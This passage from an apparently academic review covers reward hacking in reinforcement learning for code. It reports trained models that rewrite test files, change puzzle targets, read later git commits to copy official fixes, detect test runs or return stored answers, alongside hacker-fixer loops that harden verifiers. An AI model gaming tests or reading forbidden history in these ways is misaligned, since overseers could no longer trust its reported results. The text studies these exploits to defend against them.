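Gupta and Joshi applied the distinction between random and systematic errors to the 58 studies in their review. This distinction reconciles the claim by Plesner's and Lv's groups that imperfect checks are good enough with *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Plesner's and Lv's groups flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced right answers with mistakes the model tends to make. The average score across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

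El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, which seems to contradict "rate, not fate". But they trained for a fixed length and penalized drift from the reference model, and Rad's theory predicts a lower endpoint under such a penalty. $J = 0$ predicts the failure of Lv's models at 50% flips, but Llama's collapse at 30% has no such explanation.

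The distinction also does not settle why rewards that carry no information can raise a model's score. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500-problem set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the gain from random rewards comes from the training algorithm, test problems the model had already seen, or the model's strength before training.

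The review took the distinction from Egashira's study, so the two are not independent support for it. The review's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of its 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review does include collapses caused by errors that nobody planted. In one, a model judge approved answers that opened with common reasoning phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

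### From arithmetic to gaps in tests

Egashira and colleagues did not train on code, but they name code generation as an area to study next. A gap in a test suite is consistent, like the faults they planted. When they made the "python" fault work only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it. This is some evidence for drawing fresh test inputs for each group, though with 100 random years, a leap-year program without the 400 rule would still pass far more than half of the time.

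Conditional advantage gives a plausible forecast of how honest mistakes affect training. In the leap-year group, five of the eight programs include the rule for years divisible by 100, and the three-test suite accepts all five. Two of these are correct, each with a true advantage of +1.73, and three are wrong, each with −0.58, so the conditional advantage of including the rule is the average, about +0.35. When a common behaviour has a positive conditional advantage, this suggests that the policy will learn most of the task and then plateau. Hard-coding the tested years has a negative conditional advantage, but it should die out because it is usually rare at the start.

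The largest difference is that the planted words earned a reward on every problem, while most gaps in tests affect only one task. Leaving out the 400 rule earns nothing on a sorting problem, so the mistake is less likely to become a habit. This may be why Zhang's training on MBPP's leaky tests raised the training reward without changing held-out accuracy. Copying visible answers, editing test files and skipping unusual inputs that suites seldom check can earn rewards across tasks, so these behaviours are more like the planted words "Certainly" and "python".

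The forecast that rare hacks die out also depends on how often the policy can earn the reward honestly. The arithmetic models solved about a fifth of the problems before training, so correct answers competed with the triggers from the start. On a task that the policy never solves, even a rare hard-coded program can be the only rewarded sample in its group. In a study by Gupta and Joshi, where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, hacking likewise succeeded most readily when honest reward was scarce.

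## Training on weak and on strengthened tests, 2025 and 2026

In the arithmetic experiments, a flaw in the reward did the most damage when one habit could exploit it on every problem. Most gaps in test suites can be exploited on only one task, so they may do less harm. Researchers can check this by training two copies of a policy on the same coding tasks with different tests. They ran several such experiments in 2025 and 2026, though some also varied other factors. In the better-controlled ones, stronger tests raised held-out scores by between a fifth of a point and almost four points.

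### Mixing in badly tested problems

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on 8,520 programming contest problems. They left out problems with several right answers, chose tests that covered edge cases and very large inputs, and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. Checking 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds, compared with four seconds for as many mathematics answers.

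They then trained on two worse versions of the data. In one, they added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed the tests. The policy's accuracy on new problems soon stopped improving. In the other, they added problems with weak tests, and accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training.

Some weak tests came from the problems that Agentica and Together AI had filtered using the official solutions to train their model DeepCoder. Chen's group found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's tests but failed the official ones.

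Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to ignore unusual cases or to write slow programs that try every possibility. This is plausible because both kinds of program can earn a reward on many problems. But they did not test the explanation, and their comparison changed more than the tests. The added problems were unfiltered, so they may also have differed in difficulty or included tests that reject correct programs. The sudden drop is therefore stronger evidence of harm from careless data than of harm from false positives.

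They attribute the plateau to tests that fail correct code and so train the policy away from good algorithms. Under GRPO, such tests can have this effect only when another program in the group passes.

### Five suites for the same problems

A cleaner design keeps the problems the same and changes the test suites. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, using about 3,300 medium-difficulty problems from CodeContests+. They built their own suite, RobustTests, starting from programs that are nearly correct.

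A model writes many attempts at a problem, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. If two attempts pass and fail the same tests, it keeps only one. A model then reads batches of these faulty programs and writes new tests meant to break at least one of them. A validator removes inputs that violate the problem's rules, the reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the pipeline drops any test that every faulty program passes. It then groups tests that catch the same programs and picks representatives from the groups, so a small suite covers many kinds of mistake.

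The leap-year task shows a weakness in this method. With the original three tests, the pipeline would keep a program that checks only division by 4, which fails on 1900, and one that always answers "no", which fails on 2024. It would discard the program without the 400 rule, which passes all three tests and so looks correct. If a model proposed the year 2000 as a new test, that test would catch only the always-"no" program, just as 2024 does. The two tests would then fall into the same group, and the pipeline might keep 2024. This is less likely with real problems, which start with far more tests and faulty programs. Still, the method targets mistakes that the old suite already catches, and the new tests catch others only if they go beyond those examples.

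The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on each suite, using at most about 40 tests per problem. The table gives the LiveCodeBench scores. The "graded" reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed.

| Tests that paid the reward | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | all-or-nothing | 65.75 |
| HardTests method | all-or-nothing | 65.25 |
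| CodeContests+ | all-or-nothing | 65.41 |
| CodeContests+ | graded | 66.30 |
| CodeContests-O | all-or-nothing | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | all-or-nothing | 67.84 |
| RobustTests | graded | 68.39 |

The advertised gain of three points comes from comparing a graded reward on RobustTests with all-or-nothing rewards on the other suites. With all-or-nothing rewards on every suite, RobustTests leads CodeContests+ by 2.43 points and CodeContests-O, the best of the other suites, by 1.63. The graded reward adds another 0.55 points. About four fifths of the gain over CodeContests+ therefore comes from the tests.

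Some of that gain needed no new tests. Selecting a varied set of 40 existing CodeContests+ tests raised the score from 65.41 to 66.91. Writing new tests without the selection step gave 66.82, so each half of the method alone added about 1.5 points.

Results for the other four suites were within a point of one another, despite their very different methods. CodeContests-O revises its tests after running correct and incorrect solutions on them, while for the simplest suite a model wrote tests directly and corrected them against the reference solution. The generators and validators of the more elaborate methods made no visible difference to the trained model. The similar results for HardTests and CodeContests+ fit the theory of reward errors, since the rates in Zhou's comparison give the two suites nearly the same $J$ (0.62 and 0.60). Gaps of this size can also be chance, as the fine-tuning experiment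 with HardTests suggested.

Validators mattered more when the tests were designed to be difficult. Without its validator, RobustTests scored 66.02 with the all-or-nothing reward and lost most of its advantage. The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but a manual check found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid. If each test in a 40-test suite had an independent 10% chance of failing a correct program, fewer than 2% of correct programs would pass. Training could hardly have worked at that rate, so either the faulty tests must be concentrated in some problems or correct programs must often pass them anyway.

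The graded reward is meant to reduce the effect of such errors by giving a correct program some credit when it fails one bad test. It helped most without the validator, where it added 1.19 points. Changing the weight of the partial credit between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference. This is expected under GRPO, which largely cancels the weight when no program in a group passes every test.

### Three tests against a hundred

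Zhang (not the Zhang of RobustTests) isolated the effect of the tests more strictly, training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. The reward for one copy came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the reward for the other came from the roughly 105 extra tests per task in MBPP+. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds, then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

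Zhang *preregistered* the main analysis, fixing the question and the criteria in writing before seeing the data. The weak tests would count as harmless on average if they lowered the held-out pass rate by less than 1.5 points, with 95% confidence, and if the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not rise during training.

The policy trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead on 292 held-out problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the permitted margin. The policy trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training, which would have made it look much better if reward were the only measure, but it had no such advantage on the held-out problems.

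The bound is less reassuring given how little the policies gained from training. Both improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. Zhang also points out that the experiment couldn't reliably detect true differences between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The result rules out a large loss at this scale, but not one that would matter in longer training.

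The MBPP+ tests have errors of their own. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected. Zhang discloses that language models ran the analysis and drafted the paper, but Zhang made the rulings on individual tasks. Only an estimated 47.6% of the programs were wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, expected a different convention or ran into time and memory limits. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the audit identified more faulty tests. The share of wrong programs was 45.4% for the DeepSeek models and 62.8% for the Llama models, though the Llama figure received the least checking.

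Both policies therefore learned from flawed rewards, one too lenient and the other sometimes too strict. The policy trained on the extra tests did only slightly better, even though the held-out problems used the same kind of test, which should have favoured it.

An average over all problems could hide damage on a few. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where Zhang had found the original tests to be weak, the policy trained on the extra tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that lead, Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference for the DeepSeek model was 1.39 points in the opposite direction. The result is weak evidence, but it justifies repeating the comparison with more tasks.

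### Predicting where the reward leaks

To measure how weak each task's tests were, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task before training and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Of the eight leap-year attempts, five pass the three original tests and three of those five fail on the year 2000, so the task's leakiness would be 60%.

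Leakiness predicted on which tasks training would reward programs that fail the extra tests. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.80 (1 means the two measures rank the tasks identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). It was 0.79 after Zhang controlled for task difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the DeepSeek and Llama models. On the 77 training tasks with some leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the rewards for failing programs.

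A high correlation is not very surprising, because the measurement before training used the same model, tasks and suites as the training itself, and the model changed little in 400 steps. The 16 programs are therefore close to an early sample of the rollouts. Calculating leakiness also requires a stronger suite, which a trainer could simply use as the reward. The measure is more useful when the stronger tests are too slow to run on every rollout, or when somebody has to check them by hand, because it shows which suites to examine first. However, it misses some weak suites, and training exposed 74 leaky tasks that had looked clean in the original samples.

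The RobustTests researchers used a measure that needs only a collection of faulty programs. For each test they record which of $M$ faulty programs it catches, and then calculate

$$\text{TSP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s} -\frac{n_s}{N}\log_2\frac{n_s}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of tests. The formula makes sense if $n_s$ is the number of tests that catch the same set $s$ of programs, so that test case space polarization (TSP) is high when different tests catch different programs. Policies trained on suites with a higher TSP scored higher on LiveCodeBench. But the comparison covers only a handful of suites, and RobustTests picks its tests for the same kind of variety that TSP measures.

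TSP can also fall when a suite improves. Suppose there are three faulty leap-year programs: one checks only division by 4, one always answers "no" and one always answers "yes". The tests 2024, 2023 and 1900 each catch a different combination of these programs, so TSP is $\log_2 3 / 3$, or 0.53. A test for 2000 catches the same program as 2024, so adding it lowers TSP to 0.50, although it is the only test in the suite that would catch a program that applies the 100-year rule but omits the 400-year exception.

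Neither measure is a coverage figure or a mutation score. Leakiness resembles a mutation score in which the policy's own wrong programs serve as the mutants, but it also depends on how often the policy writes correct programs. The RobustTests group compared benchmark scores rather than hacking, and Zhang searched the rewarded wrong programs for signs of hacking and found none. These results therefore don't show whether a suite with a higher mutation score would reduce reward hacking.

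### Selected or learned

A weak test suite could teach a policy to make mistakes the tests miss, or merely fail to correct mistakes the policy already makes. Zhang calls the second possibility "selection" and argues that it fits the MBPP data better.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests (false positives) was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be chance. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same wrong answers. On nine of the eleven tasks that kept producing false positives, the characteristic wrong answer was at least as common in these samples as after training (seven of eleven by another way of averaging). On the task with the most false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single wrong solution.

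The reward still sometimes pushed the policy in the wrong direction. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so GRPO reinforced only programs that the stronger suite would have rejected. The rates for the DeepSeek and Llama models were 13.7% and 13.9%. By the audit's estimate, about half of these programs were actually wrong.

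A habit may need more than 400 steps to form, but Zhang also found no growth in a preregistered run of 800 steps with the two smaller models. The experiment was large enough to make this result meaningful for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model it would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

The case for selection is good, but it rests on small models, short programs and the same 250 tasks throughout. A policy that improves by only two or three points in total has not changed much, so the absence of new bad habits is weak evidence about a long training run that changes the model far more. Zhang limits the claims to this scale and notes that other researchers have seen exploitation increase with task length.

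### Stronger tests for bug fixes

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on longer tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that fixes bugs in real projects. They began with 17,861 training tasks whose tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone and ran each task's tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

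One issue in Pillow, an image library, reported that inverting a black-and-white image caused an error. The test that decided the reward called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. The agent also found that the tests for 3,143 other tasks (17.6%) were too strict, usually because they required the developers' own implementation.

The same agent then strengthened the weak suites. Every added check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour, and the new suite still had to accept the gold patch and reject the old code. In a typical case, the issue asked for doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code blocks in documentation files, to accept whole directories. A wrong patch passed the weak suite even though it looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst`, whatever the user's settings. A new test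 used a custom ending and rejected the patch. A typical strengthened task gained about 30 lines of test code.

This gave the researchers 4,889 tasks with both an original and a strengthened test suite, and they trained one copy of the model on each set of suites. After 200 steps, the copy trained on the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The copy trained on the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. The untrained model solved 47.4%.

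A lead of 3.6 points is about 17 tasks, and Liu and colleagues say that most of their comparisons used a single run for each version. The lead held at every step where they compared the two copies, which is somewhat reassuring, but successive scores from one run are not independent. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some wrong patches, so it could understate the harm if the policy learned to write incomplete fixes that both sets of tests miss.

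Weak tests did extra damage in this setup because of a rule meant to save computing time. Once all eight rollouts in a group passed a task's tests, training dropped that task for good. By step 250, the policy trained on the original tests had dropped 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained on the strengthened tests. Some of the difference probably consists of tasks that the first policy had not really solved and never had another chance to learn. This loss would be smaller if training kept returning to every task.

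The paper's best result, 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, came from a run on 7,500 other tasks whose original tests the agent had judged sound, according to an appendix. The score is therefore not evidence for strengthening, although the conclusion attributes it to better data and stronger tests together. The researchers have also run the strengthened suites against known wrong patches for only 20 tasks, so nobody knows what share of wrong patches the new suites reject.

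The gain is still many times larger than the one on MBPP. One likely reason is how the tasks were chosen. Every test suite in the bug-fixing comparison had accepted a wrong patch, while only 77 of the 250 MBPP tasks showed any leakiness, and half of that leakiness was caused by the stronger tests. The bug-fixing model also learned much more, gaining between 8 and 12 points, so there was more learning for a better reward to affect. The two experiments also differ in model, task length and number of runs, and a study that varied only the share of weakly tested tasks would help to separate these causes.

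### Exploits that stronger tests don't stop

A test suite runs inside a *harness*, the files and programs that start the tests and report the results. If a policy can tamper with the harness or find the solution in its surroundings, the quality of the tests makes no difference. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that separates this problem from weak tests. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 20, `(3 + 7) * 2` is correct.

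The test checks that the expression equals the target and uses every number exactly once, so no wrong expression passes. But the policy can edit both the test file and the problem file, so it can make the test always report success or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original problem and never used that check as a reward.

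The researchers trained eight ordinary models on this task, and only two learned to hack. They then tried a common preparatory step, first training a model on a stronger model's worked examples. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which the filter couldn't remove because a successful hack passes the tests by definition.

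After training on these examples, models that had previously resisted hacking began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but several were exploiting the reward within 100 steps. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero. Success on the real task levelled off or declined as hacking increased. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier in three small models.

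How the models hacked also depended on the examples. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples, almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without any, always changed the target and never touched the tests. Adding test cases would not have stopped either hack, but a trainer can stop both by running a clean copy of the tests on the original problem.

A similar shortcut appeared in the bug-fixing work. The container for a task often includes the project's full history, including the commit that fixed the bug, so the model can see the official patch by running a single command. In one run, which trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the history left in place, the model looked at later commits in about 5% of rollouts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. This raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strengthened tests would not have helped, because a test suite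 has to accept the official patch. Liu and colleagues now delete the later history before each rollout. In one earlier run, they discovered only after 240 steps that the deletion had not happened.

The rise from 5% to 99% shows learned exploitation, whereas the rate on MBPP stayed flat at 15%. Reading the history works on nearly every task, so each success makes the policy more likely to try it again. The two cases also differ in model size and task length, but the contrast fits the pattern in the arithmetic experiments.

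Khalifa's group found that hacking learned on the number puzzles carried over to HumanEval, where a monitor model looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in the company's production coding environments, after learning to hack tests there, went on to misbehave in other ways. Zhang, summarising that result, argues that it depends on the model treating what it does as cheating, and that honest mistakes which happen to pass are not treated this way. If so, rewarding a program that omits the 400 rule should not lead to the same misbehaviour, but the MBPP experiment did not check for this.

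## Attacking and repairing test suites, 2026

The Arctic-SWE researchers had an agent write wrong patches, checked which ones passed, and then strengthened their training suites. In 2026 several groups turned these steps into a loop, in which one model attacks a suite, another repairs it, and the attacker tries again. The loops block many attacks, but the models also write many broken tests. Audits still disagree widely about how many accepted patches are wrong. On one benchmark, one audit found 43.5% and another confirmed only 0.9%.

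### How the loop works

The attacker looks for a solution that passes a task's tests without solving the task. If it finds one, the task is *hackable*, and the fixer writes a test meant to reject the attack. The new test joins the suite only if the reference solution passes it and the attack fails it.

Suppose the attacker passes the three leap-year tests with the function that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. The table shows three tests that a fixer might propose.

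| Proposed test | Correct program | Attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (yes) | passes | fails | keep |
| 2100 (yes) | fails | fails | discard, because the expected answer is wrong |
| 2001 (no) | passes | passes | discard, because it blocks nothing |

If the attacker can see or guess the new test, it adds 2000 to its list of "yes" years and passes again. The fixer can block all such lists by comparing each submission with the reference on newly drawn years, whereas adding one year per round never ends the cycle. Repeating the attack shows which repair the fixer made.

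A repaired test suite can meet these two conditions and still reject a correct program that differs from the reference, such as one that answers "yes" for the year 0 where the reference raises an error. Some loops therefore add a *solver*, a model that attempts the task honestly after each repair. If the solver fails, the loop discards the repair.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a version without an attacker. It altered the gold patches of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, as in mutation testing, and for 77% of the tasks at least one altered patch passed every test. A language model produced such patches for 380 tasks, and mechanical mutation operators for only 50. Every new test had to reject an altered patch that had passed, and accept both the gold patch and copies of it with renamed variables or restructured loops. This requirement removes tests tied to the wording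 of the code, but it would keep a test that expects an error for the year 0, because every rewritten copy raises the same error. A model therefore screened the tests as well.

The 1,014 new tests, written for 211 tasks, lowered the success rates of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. One task was to change how Django encodes special characters in web text. The developers also updated the function that decodes the text, but their tests covered only the encoding function, so a patch that left the decoding function unchanged passed.

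### Hackers, fixers and solvers

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied command-line tasks for agents, such as configuring a server. Each task has a *verifier*, the scripts and files that inspect the result and assign the reward. The researchers told three strong models to find shortcuts on 1,968 tasks without showing them the verifiers, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). A model judge separated hacks from honest solutions, and a manual check of 49 of the hackable tasks found no false alarms.

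Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes. The models passed by faking the software packages, faking the running process, or replacing the program that reports the sizes. A verifier that blocks only one of these methods still accepts the other two.

In each round of the loop, the hacker gets up to three attempts. If one succeeds, the fixer sees the attack and edits the verifier, and the edit stays only if the solver can still pass. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times or after ten rounds. Zhong and colleagues extended the loop by letting the hacker read the verifier, which made up for using a weaker model, and by having the fixers share repairs between tasks with common grading code.

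The researchers built the defences with Gemini 3 Flash and tested them against stronger models. KernelBench, one of their two test cases, asks for fast programs for graphics processors. The attack success rate there fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave that model descriptions of published exploits, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

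The zeros on KernelBench are partly due to its design. All its tasks share one verifier, so a repair for one task protects the others, and the researchers focused the evaluation on a single task. They also used the reference solution in place of a solver. A fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference didn't use that method and still passed.

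### Weaker models against stronger attackers

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended the loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the verifier into a separate container and copied in only the files that the task asks the agent to produce, so an agent could no longer tamper with the grading programs directly. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, then served as both hacker and fixer. Each repaired verifier had to pass a review for weakened checks, accept a stored set of legitimate solutions, and leave the task solvable for a model that saw only the instructions.

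The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as shares of its attempts. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, in which the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single repair.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
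| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Single repair, with the three checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without the checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier accounts for more than half of the drop in attacks without help. The loop then roughly halved what remained, and it did better than a single repair on every kind of attack. The three checks protect correct solutions but make repairs less strict. Without them, a single repair blocked more attacks but also made Opus 5 fail about ten more of every hundred honest attempts.

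A model that can read the verifier still succeeds 63.1% of the time, so a leaked verifier remains a serious problem. Even 12.1% would be a lot in training, where the model that read future commits went from doing so in 5% of rollouts to 99%. But these attackers were told to cheat, and an ordinary policy may start with a much lower rate. Luna could also already solve all 102 tasks, so the results may not carry over to harder ones.

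Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, but they give different counts of hackable tasks. The later paper assigns the hacks to 409 of 1,860 tasks. These include 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, where the earlier paper counted 13. The papers may differ in how they treat tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

### How many tasks an attacker can break

Attack rates are hard to interpret unless someone checks that the attacking patches are wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran this check on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The prompt gave the attacking model the issue text, the fail-to-pass tests and a 30-line excerpt from the start of the gold patch. The model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue.

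Rajan discarded passing patches whose text matched the gold patch and tested the rest with *differential probes*, an approach borrowed from PatchDiff. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue described. The script ran twice on the gold patch, to remove inputs with unstable results, and once on each candidate. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch on at least one input.

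For the calendar library whose users complained about 1900, a probe might test the years 1900, 2000 and 2024. A patch without the 400 rule differs from the gold patch on only one of these years, 2000, which the issue doesn't mention. Counting differences only on inputs the issue describes would therefore miss this mistake, while counting them on all inputs would include harmless differences, such as how each patch handles the year 0.

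| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The hackability rate of the same suites was more than twice as high with the stronger attacker, so the rate means little unless the attacker is named. All the tasks come from two projects, Astropy and Django. The confirmed hacks included patches that detected when a test was running, recognised the test's file names or returned a fixed value.

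The comparison with the gold patch removed three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 had seemed to hack, because in those three it had written the official fix. Without the gold patch in its prompt, Sonnet 5.5 wrote the official fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, although the model may also have remembered the fix.

Rajan also checked whether hackable tasks raise models' scores. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was nearly the same, 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests at all. Tasks that are easy to hack are usually easy to solve as well. The three runs combined still gave some evidence that weak tests raise scores by a small additional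 amount.

### Repairs that reject the correct patch

Rajan then had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the attacks. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one expected the opposite of a function's documented behavior. If a trainer added one of these tests to a suite, every correct patch would receive zero reward.

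Running each test on the gold patch removes these errors, but it doesn't catch tests that accept the attack. Some pipelines have a model judge whether a test blocks its attack, so Rajan ran the judged tests on the attacks too. Rajan could check 61 verdicts that a test blocked its attack by execution, and 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the gold patch and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the attack. After Rajan filtered out tests that failed on the gold patch, 26 of 42 verdicts were right.

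Results were worse for whole tasks, because a repair has to block every known attack. In the run without the filter, the judge labeled seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but running a test on two patches takes little compute, so there's no good reason to rely on the judge's verdict instead.

The checks also revealed two mistakes in the audit's own software. Three repair runs had targeted 20 attacks, but another run had overwritten the file that held the attacks, so 19 of them differed from the patches that had passed the tests. When only part of a patch fitted, a script had applied that part and run the tests. Neither mistake raised an error. Rajan corrected the scripts and withdrew an earlier claim that nine of eleven tasks had been repaired.

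### Wrong patches in training data

The same probes can measure how many wrong patches a suite has already accepted. SWE-smith published the 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. It kept only trajectories whose patch passed the tests, so the suites acted as a filter instead of a reinforcement learning reward.

Rajan probed patches from 12 of the projects, excluding those identical to the official fix, and got a clear result for 873. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the fix on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue described. A model then compared each of the 169 with its issue and classified 60 as wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless differences included the order or formatting of results, and in 15 of these 91 cases the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than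 the official fix.

A second model, which wasn't given the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and labelled another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. The rate among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower, because about 7% of the patches Rajan extracted were identical to the fix and so weren't probed.

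Some of the wrong patches look like unfinished work, such as one that loads only 400 of 589 components. Others are hacks, including one that recognised the test's random seeds and returned stored answers. Only the hacks raise the concern from the number-puzzle experiment, where fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% hacked examples was enough to make several models start hacking.

In trajectories from R2E-Gym, the same method judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong. In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces data set, a stricter version that required several model reviews to agree judged 2.3% of 384 patches wrong. Rajan also extended the SWE-smith audit and confirmed 324 wrong patches in total. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that the official fix passes and the wrong patch fails.

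### Mutating correct outputs

Some tasks ask for data instead of code, such as a fitted curve or a reconstructed image, and the verifier compares the result with known values. Rajan tested these verifiers by damaging the reference solution's outputs, for example by rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, deleting part of a file or replacing values with constants. A sound verifier should reject every clearly wrong version. The method is mutation testing applied to outputs, and it needs no language model.

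Suppose a task asks for a table of all the leap years from 2001 to 2400, and the verifier checks only that the table has 97 rows and that its smallest value is 2004. A damaged table could keep 2004, replace the other 96 years with any later numbers, and still pass.

Rajan made 780 damaged outputs for 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. In 35 tasks the verifier accepted nothing clearly wrong. Four other verifiers accepted values further from the right answer than the task allows. The remaining one checked only the row count and the smallest value of each table, as in the leap-year example.

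An attacking agent given an hour per task had failed on all 61 tasks that it finished, including four of those five. An attacker needs an easy way to produce a wrong answer that passes, but a loose tolerance mostly rewards honest attempts that come close. A loose tolerance can still harm training. When the arithmetic verifier accepted sums within 10% of the right answer, the models' progress towards exact answers levelled off early.

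### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI revised the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, about 30% of which OpenAI had estimated to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they individually repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The main audit compared each task's instructions with its tests, examined failed runs by strong agents, and flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per task, deciding whether the flags were right. If a hidden test required something the instructions left out, they added it to the instructions and never changed the test to match. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then solved the task from the new text, and the change stayed only if this solution passed.

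One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test accepted only the folder name without its `.app` ending, but the instructions didn't include this rule. No agent had passed the original version. After the engineers added the rule, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

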